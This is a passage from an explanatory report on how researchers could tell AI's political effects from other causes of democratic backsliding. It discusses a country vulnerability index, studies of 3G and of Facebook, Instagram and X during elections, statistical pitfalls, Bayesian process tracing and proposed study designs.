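Countries' rankings also depend on how their scores are averaged. Suppose one country scores 90 on four of the five weaknesses and 30 on polarization, while another scores 75 on all five. An ordinary average puts the first country ahead, by 78 to 75. A geometric average, which multiplies the five scores and takes the fifth root, is pulled down more by the single low score and puts the second country ahead, by 75 to about 72. When CORDA was recalculated with a geometric average, New Zealand fell from 10th place to 19th.

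A vulnerability index is a forecast, so a low score is not evidence that AI has already damaged a country's institutions. CORDA is intended to measure risks that have not yet materialised. Even if the countries with low scores backslide most over the next five years, that would prove little about AI. The conditions measured by the 88 general indicators could explain the result, because weak democracies were already more likely to weaken further.

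To test the AI part, researchers would have to check whether adding the 29 AI indicators to the other 88 improves predictions. The pilot would also need to cover more government uses of AI, including surveillance and uses inside the executive branch, both of which its makers hope to add.

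## How to tell an effect of AI from other causes of political change

Comparing countries can't isolate the effect of AI, because it reached nearly all of them within a few years. Researchers had the same problem with mobile internet and social media, which also spread while democracy was declining, and they have had longer to work on it. Their findings are the closest precedent for AI, but they conflict with each other, partly because each kind of study measures something different. Research on AI is likely to produce the same conflicts.

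### Mobile internet and trust in government

The broadest evidence comes from the spread of 3G, the first mobile networks that let people browse freely and watch videos on a phone. Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (*3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, 2020) combined data on 3G coverage with Gallup interviews of 840,537 people in 2,232 regions of 116 countries from 2008 to 2017. They compared changes in opinion in regions that gained coverage with changes over the same years in regions that did not.

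In the average region, 39% of the population gained access during the decade. The researchers estimate that this lowered confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51%, and raised the share of people who thought the government was corrupt by 1.4 points, from 77%.

Phone companies don't choose regions at random. If they started with fast-growing cities where people were already turning against the government, 3G would seem to have caused a change that began before it arrived. Guriev and colleagues found no fall in government approval in regions that were about to gain coverage. Lightning slows the building of mobile networks because power surges make them costly to maintain, so they also predicted coverage from the frequency of lightning strikes, and got similar results. The studies of Chinese protests used weather in much the same way. This method fails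 if lightning affects politics by some other route. Confidence in the local police did not change when 3G arrived. People can see for themselves how the police behave, so a fall in confidence would have suggested that discontent was growing for other reasons.

Whether the lost confidence was bad for democracy is less clear, because many people were apparently learning something true about their governments. Approval fell only where the government didn't censor the internet, and it fell further where the government controlled the traditional media. Real corruption scandals raised perceived corruption more in regions with 3G than in regions without, while the least corrupt governments, such as Denmark's, gained approval.

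The spread of 3G also affected elections. In 33 European democracies, the share of people with 3G access in an average region rose from 37% to 90% over the decade. Guriev and colleagues estimate that this increase lowered the governing party's vote share by 4.7 percentage points and raised the share of right-wing populists by 4.6 points and of left-wing populists by 3.6. Other opposition parties gained nothing. A technology that makes incumbents lose votes does not obviously help them entrench themselves, though it may bring to power a party that later tries to. The study did not examine what the winners did to courts or the press.

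### Experiments during the 2020 US election

Individual experiments on social media found much less. In 2020, academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, on experiments around the US presidential election. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports the simplest of them. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, paid a random 27% of them $150 each to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the vote, and paid the others $25 each to stay off for one week.

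People who left Facebook posted less about politics and knew less about the news. They did not become measurably less polarized, and their view of the election's legitimacy hardly changed. The researchers could rule out an average effect on perceived legitimacy larger than 0.04 standard deviations in either direction, and an effect on turnout larger than about 1.6 percentage points.

The result for vote choice is harder to dismiss. Leaving Facebook reduced support for Donald Trump by about as much as if 1.3% of his voters had switched to Joe Biden. This result would pass the usual test of statistical significance, but it narrowly failed the stricter test that the researchers had committed to in advance because they were examining many outcomes. They consider the estimate large enough to matter in a close election, but they note that opinions of Trump barely changed, which is a reason for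 caution.

In the other experiments, people stayed on the platforms but saw different posts. Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) describes two led by the political scientist Andrew Guess. One involved about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, some of whom saw the newest posts first instead of posts chosen by an algorithm. Those users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not change significantly. The other experiment removed all reshared posts from some people's feeds. Those people saw less political news and knew less about it, but their attitudes also stayed the same.

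Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested whether hearing mostly from their own side makes people more extreme. For three months, they reduced posts from like-minded sources to 36% of what some of their 23,377 participants saw, compared with 54% for the control group. They detected no change in any of eight measures of attitudes, including polarization and belief in false claims.

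Nearly everyone in these experiments had already used the platforms for years, and taking away a technology need not reverse what it did when it was new, so the results don't establish that feeds matter little. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off. In summer 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the platform's algorithmic feed or to a chronological one for about seven weeks. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had no effect on people who had been using it.

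The researchers found that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and that people kept following them after it was turned off, which is a likely reason for the asymmetry. Only about 1,200 people were in the group that started without the algorithm, and neither party loyalty nor hostility between the parties changed. Still, the asymmetry matters for research on AI, because an experiment that takes chatbots away from habitual users for a month could find no effect even if the first years of use had changed their politics.

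### Why the studies disagree

Combining more studies doesn't resolve the conflict. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2022) covered 496 articles. People who used more digital media tended to take part in politics more and, less consistently, to know more about it. They also tended to trust institutions less, and in most studies digital media use was associated with polarization and support for populists. Only 24 of the articles had designs that could establish causation, and their findings were mostly in the same directions as these correlations.

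*A Comment on "A Systematic Review of Worldwide Causal and Correlational Evidence"* (Xia, Ye and Debnath, 2025) screened 2,567 more recent papers, added 110 of them and confirmed the main findings. But more correlations of the same kind don't show what is driving them. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *The evidence is piling up*, Oswald calls for research on "What causes what?" The systematic review deliberately left out institutions and the behaviour of political leaders, so it provides evidence about what citizens think and do, but not about whether courts or legislatures weakened.

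Much of the disagreement between the experiments and the 3G study probably arises because they hold different things fixed. Suppose social media lower everyone's trust in government by 3 points, 1 because of what people see in their own feeds and 2 because friends repeat it and newspapers write about it. A researcher who pays one person to leave Facebook will see that person's trust recover by 1 point at most, since the friends and the newspapers have not changed. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment could not show what would happen if many people left at once.

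A study of whole regions can pick up all 3 points, because everyone in a region gets the new technology at the same time. But it will also pick up the effect of a factory closing in the same year, unless the researchers know about the closure and adjust for it.

Regional studies also miss effects on a country as a whole, which matter a great deal for backsliding. In one version of their analysis, Guriev and colleagues adjusted for everything that changed across a whole country in a given year. This removes the effects of national recessions and scandals, but also any effect the internet had nationwide. If social media help a governing party win support for packing the constitutional court, people in regions with and without 3G live under the same packed court, so comparing those regions shows no difference.

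The studies differ in other ways too. Five weeks without Facebook is a small change compared with a decade of mobile internet, and American voters in October 2020 were hearing about the election from many other sources. So the null results from the experiments and the losses of trust in the 3G study can both be right. Similarly, a chatbot that hardly influences the people who talk to it could still have a larger effect through the press, the parties and other voters, but someone would have to demonstrate that effect.

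### Obstacles to attribution

A **confounder** can make a harmful technology look harmless, or a harmless one look harmful. Suppose a party sends AI-made videos to the 50 districts where it expects to lose the most ground, then loses 6 points there and 3 points elsewhere. A simple comparison suggests that the videos drove voters away, even though they may have saved the party 2 points in each of the 50 districts. The opposite error could arise with Eady and colleagues' data on 2016, in which strong Republicans saw far more Russian posts than other people did. A simple comparison would wrongly attribute their votes to the posts.

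Effects also **spill over** to people outside the treated group. Iyer (2023) notes in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that participants in the experiment with chronological feeds still saw posts that friends had found through the algorithm and shared. Suppose a campaign's chatbot talks to a random half of a town, 4% of those people switch parties, and their arguments persuade 2% of the other half to switch too. Comparing the two halves gives an effect of 2 percentage points, but 3% of the whole town has switched.

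Spillovers between places can exaggerate the effect of surveillance on protest. If 1,000 protesters move from a square with face-recognition cameras to one without them, attendance falls by 1,000 in the first and rises by 1,000 in the second. Comparing the two changes would give an estimated effect of 2,000 fewer protesters, even though everyone still protested.

Some effects are **too small to detect but large enough to decide an election**. To reverse Joe Biden's narrow win in Georgia in 2020, about 6,000 people, or 0.12% of voters, would have had to switch sides. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d with the usual test, an experiment needs roughly this many people in each of two equal groups:

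People per group = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the share who would vote for the candidate anyway. With p at 0.5 and d at 0.0012, each group needs about 2.8 million people, so the whole experiment would need more people than voted in Georgia. Asking participants beforehand how they plan to vote reduces the number, perhaps tenfold, but the experiment would still need nearly 30 times as many people as the Facebook half of the deactivation study.

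This limit affected the 2020 experiments. Before seeing their results, Dean Eckles, who had once worked at Facebook, predicted effects on attitudes of 0.02 standard deviations or less (*New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions*, 2023). The estimates had standard errors of 0.01 or more, so the experiments would have failed to detect even an effect of 0.02 about half the time or more.

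Small effects like these matter more when campaigning is cheap. According to the Cato Institute, research on Facebook and Instagram advertising in 2020 found that an extra $1,000 won a party no more than 30 net votes, and that the overall impact was minimal at most. But if a campaign could achieve that maximum rate, $400,000 would win it 12,000 votes, about the margin between the candidates in Georgia.

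For many questions about AI, there is **no unexposed comparison group**. People who have never used a chatbot still hear about deepfakes on television and vote in elections where campaign staff use AI. The problem is clearest with national laws. When Hungary's parliament extended the police's power to use facial recognition, the change applied in every city on the same day, so researchers cannot compare Hungarian cities with and without it. They have to compare Hungary with its own past or with other countries, and both differ from present-day Hungary in other ways too.

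Finally, **people adapt** to a technology and to research about it. While the chronological-feed experiment was running, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithmic feed, which the control group was using, to limit false claims of voter fraud after the election. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) found in a separate dataset that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% around that time. The emergency changes may therefore explain a good part of the experiment's finding that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one.

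Political opponents also adapt. Suppose a party's chatbot wins it 2 points in one election, but its rival has an equally good chatbot by the next. A study of only the first election would overstate the technology's lasting effect, while a study of only the second might wrongly conclude that chatbots don't work, even though either party would lose votes if it alone stopped using one.

### Testing the explanation of a single case

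Statistical methods need data on many people, regions or elections, but the important questions are often about one event, such as whether AI fakes decided a particular election. Political scientists use process tracing for such cases. They list the steps by which the suspected cause would have led to the outcome, do the same for each rival explanation, and look for evidence they would expect to find under one explanation but not the others.

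Some tests can eliminate an explanation but do little to confirm it. Political scientists call these hoop tests, because an explanation has to get through the hoop to stay in consideration. Suppose a governing party blames a wave of deepfakes for its decision to license the press. If its files contain a draft of the licensing law from a year before the first deepfake, the deepfakes did not give it the idea. If the draft is newer than the deepfakes, that proves little, since the party may have wanted the law for other reasons. A smoking-gun test can strongly support an explanation but cannot eliminate it. A minister's message ordering staff to use the deepfakes as a pretext would be strong evidence of their role, but the lack of such a message would not clear the minister, who could have given the order in person.

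Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change one's mind. It uses three numbers: how likely the explanation seemed beforehand, how likely the evidence is if the explanation is true, and how likely the same evidence is if it is false.

Probability afterwards = (prior × likelihood if true) / (prior × likelihood if true + (1 − prior) × likelihood if false)

Suppose the claim that AI fakes changed who won an election has a 10% chance of being true before anyone investigates. Journalists then report that AI fakes circulated during the campaign. Such a report is 95% likely if fakes decided the result and 90% likely if they didn't, because fakes now turn up in most campaigns. The report therefore raises the probability only to 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.81), or 10.5%. A hundred more examples of fakes would not change it further if they were equally likely in both cases.

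Suppose investigators instead find evidence that had a 50% chance of coming to light if the fakes decided the election and only a 5% chance if they didn't. The probability that the fakes decided the election then rises from 10% to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.045), or about 53%. Even if the claim is true, this evidence is much less likely to turn up than the first piece, but it is far more informative because it would be so unlikely if the claim were false.

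| What investigators find | Chance if fakes decided the result | Chance if they did not | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI fakes circulated | 95% | 90% | 10.5% |
| The stronger evidence | 50% | 5% | 53% |
| No sign of the stronger evidence after a full search | 50% | 95% | 5.5% |

The last row matters because investigators tend to publish their findings and forget their unsuccessful searches. A full search that finds nothing should lower the probability by almost half.

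Internal records could provide strong evidence. For example, a campaign that polls every night might have seen its rival's support collapse within hours, only in the areas where it had sent a fake, and then moved money into spreading the fake further. Those poll results would be much more convincing than the staff's opinions about whether the fake worked.

Logs of who saw a fake would also help if researchers could match them to votes. In the United States, researchers can check whether a person voted, as Allcott and colleagues did for their participants. But the ballot is secret, so they would have to use surveys or precinct totals to learn how people voted. The logs would be most persuasive if the fake had reached a random part of its intended audience, for instance because a platform removed it before the rest saw it.

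The clearest evidence would be an official act that depended on an AI system. If police in Budapest had used facial recognition software to identify and fine thousands of strangers in the Pride crowd, each case file would have recorded the match, and nothing else would explain so many identifications. There is no comparable record of what influences voters, which is one reason an effect of surveillance on civil liberties should be easier to prove than an effect of deepfakes on an election.

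The result depends on the numbers used, and people will disagree about them. The stronger evidence raises a prior of 1% to only 9%, but it raises a prior of 30% to 81%. Investigators can at least state their numbers before they search, so that others can see whether they disagree about the evidence or the prior. They also have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Two independent findings of the stronger kind would raise a 10% prior to about 92%, but two newspaper reports based on the same leaked document count as one finding.

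Process tracing can establish what happened in one election. It can't show how often such things happen, which takes many cases or an experiment.

### Studies that researchers could run

One way to measure AI's effect is through **staggered access**, in which some places get a tool before others, as happened with 3G. Suppose a company switches on its chatbot's election features in a random 200 of a country's 400 districts before the vote and in the others afterwards. If the change in a party's vote share since the last election has a standard deviation of 3 points across districts, this comparison could reliably detect an effect of about 0.8 points. Because everyone in a district gets access together, the result would include the effect of voters persuading their neighbours.

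It would be wrong to expose some districts to a deceptive chatbot in a real election to measure its effect. But if a company already planned to introduce a safeguard gradually, such as a filter that stops a model from making fake recordings of candidates, researchers could choose which districts get it first and compare votes there with votes elsewhere. If the filter made no difference to votes, either it failed to stop the fakes or the fakes didn't influence voters. Researchers would need data on how many fakes reached voters to tell which.

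Companies already stagger access for commercial reasons. Fergusson and Molina, cited by Guriev and colleagues, found that after Facebook added a language to its interface, protests became more frequent in countries where people speak it. Researchers could study chatbots in the same way, using the date when one first worked well in each language. But companies tend to start with large, rich markets, so the timing is not random.

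If places get an AI tool at different times, researchers could compare them to find out whether it changes votes, turnout or protest. This comparison can't easily show an effect on a national court, because the court serves every district. Studying local governments partly avoids this problem, because there are hundreds of them, though they are small institutions. Researchers could check whether mayors in towns that got the tool first went on to close council meetings to the public or stop advertising in critical newspapers.

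**Temporary bans** let researchers study what changes when people lose access to AI rather than gain it. Italy's data protection authority made ChatGPT unavailable there from the end of March to the end of April 2023. A similar ban today could show the short-run effects of losing a major chatbot, for example whether parties publish less or voters know less about the candidates. Researchers would have to measure things that can change within days.

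One ban in one country is still a weak test. If researchers compared Italy with 19 other countries, Italy would have a one in 20 chance of changing the most even if the ban had no effect. People can also get around a ban by switching to another chatbot or hiding their location. Italy held no national election during the four weeks of its ban. The experiment on X also suggests that taking a technology away may not undo its earlier effects, so a ban can't show what politics would have been like if the technology had never arrived.

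Better **access to platform data** would help with every other design. It could show how many people saw a fake or asked a chatbot about a candidate, and whether they were undecided or already agreed. Outsiders now have to guess at both. Bagchi and colleagues could check the Facebook experiment only because Meta had given researchers a dataset on news links, and by 2024 Meta had not updated it for two years. They want platforms to disclose major changes to their algorithms, and they think the European Union's Digital Services Act could lead to independent audits if governments enforce it properly.

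Michael Wagner, the outside evaluator of the 2020 project, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence, according to Iyer. Gauthier and colleagues avoided this problem by working without X's cooperation. They paid volunteers to stay on their assigned feed and to install a browser extension that recorded what they saw. Researchers could ask volunteers for their chatbot conversations in the same way, though people with something to hide would probably decline. Even with complete logs, researchers would not know what someone would have believed without the conversation, so they would still need who had it to be partly random.

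Researchers could also register forecasts before an election, which takes almost no effort, because after a surprising result it is easy to find an AI-made video that seems to explain it. Eckles avoided this problem by posting numerical predictions with reasons, which made the mistakes as visible as the successes. For example, Eckles predicted that a chronological feed would reduce time on Facebook by 8%, but the actual reduction was 21%.

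The forecasts should concern differences between places, because a forecast of the national result can easily be wrong for reasons unrelated to AI, as even Romania's exit polls were. A researcher could predict that a party will do at least one percentage point better in districts where it runs AI-made advertisements than in similar districts where it doesn't. Repeated failures of this prediction would count against the theory behind it. A correct prediction wouldn't be enough to show that the advertisements caused the difference, since the party may have advertised where it was already gaining. To show a cause, researchers would also need exposure to the advertisements to be random or staggered.

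Forecasts can also address the hardest counterfactual, which is what the losing side would have done in office. Before the vote, researchers could ask country experts how they would expect each party to change the courts, the press and the electoral rules if it won. Suppose AI deception then decides the election and the winner packs the constitutional court. If the experts had expected court-packing from both parties, the deception changed which party packed the court but probably not whether it was packed. If they had expected it only from the winner, the deception is much more likely to be one of the causes. This evidence is indirect because no one can observe how the losing party would have governed, but forecasts recorded before the vote can't be adjusted to fit the result.
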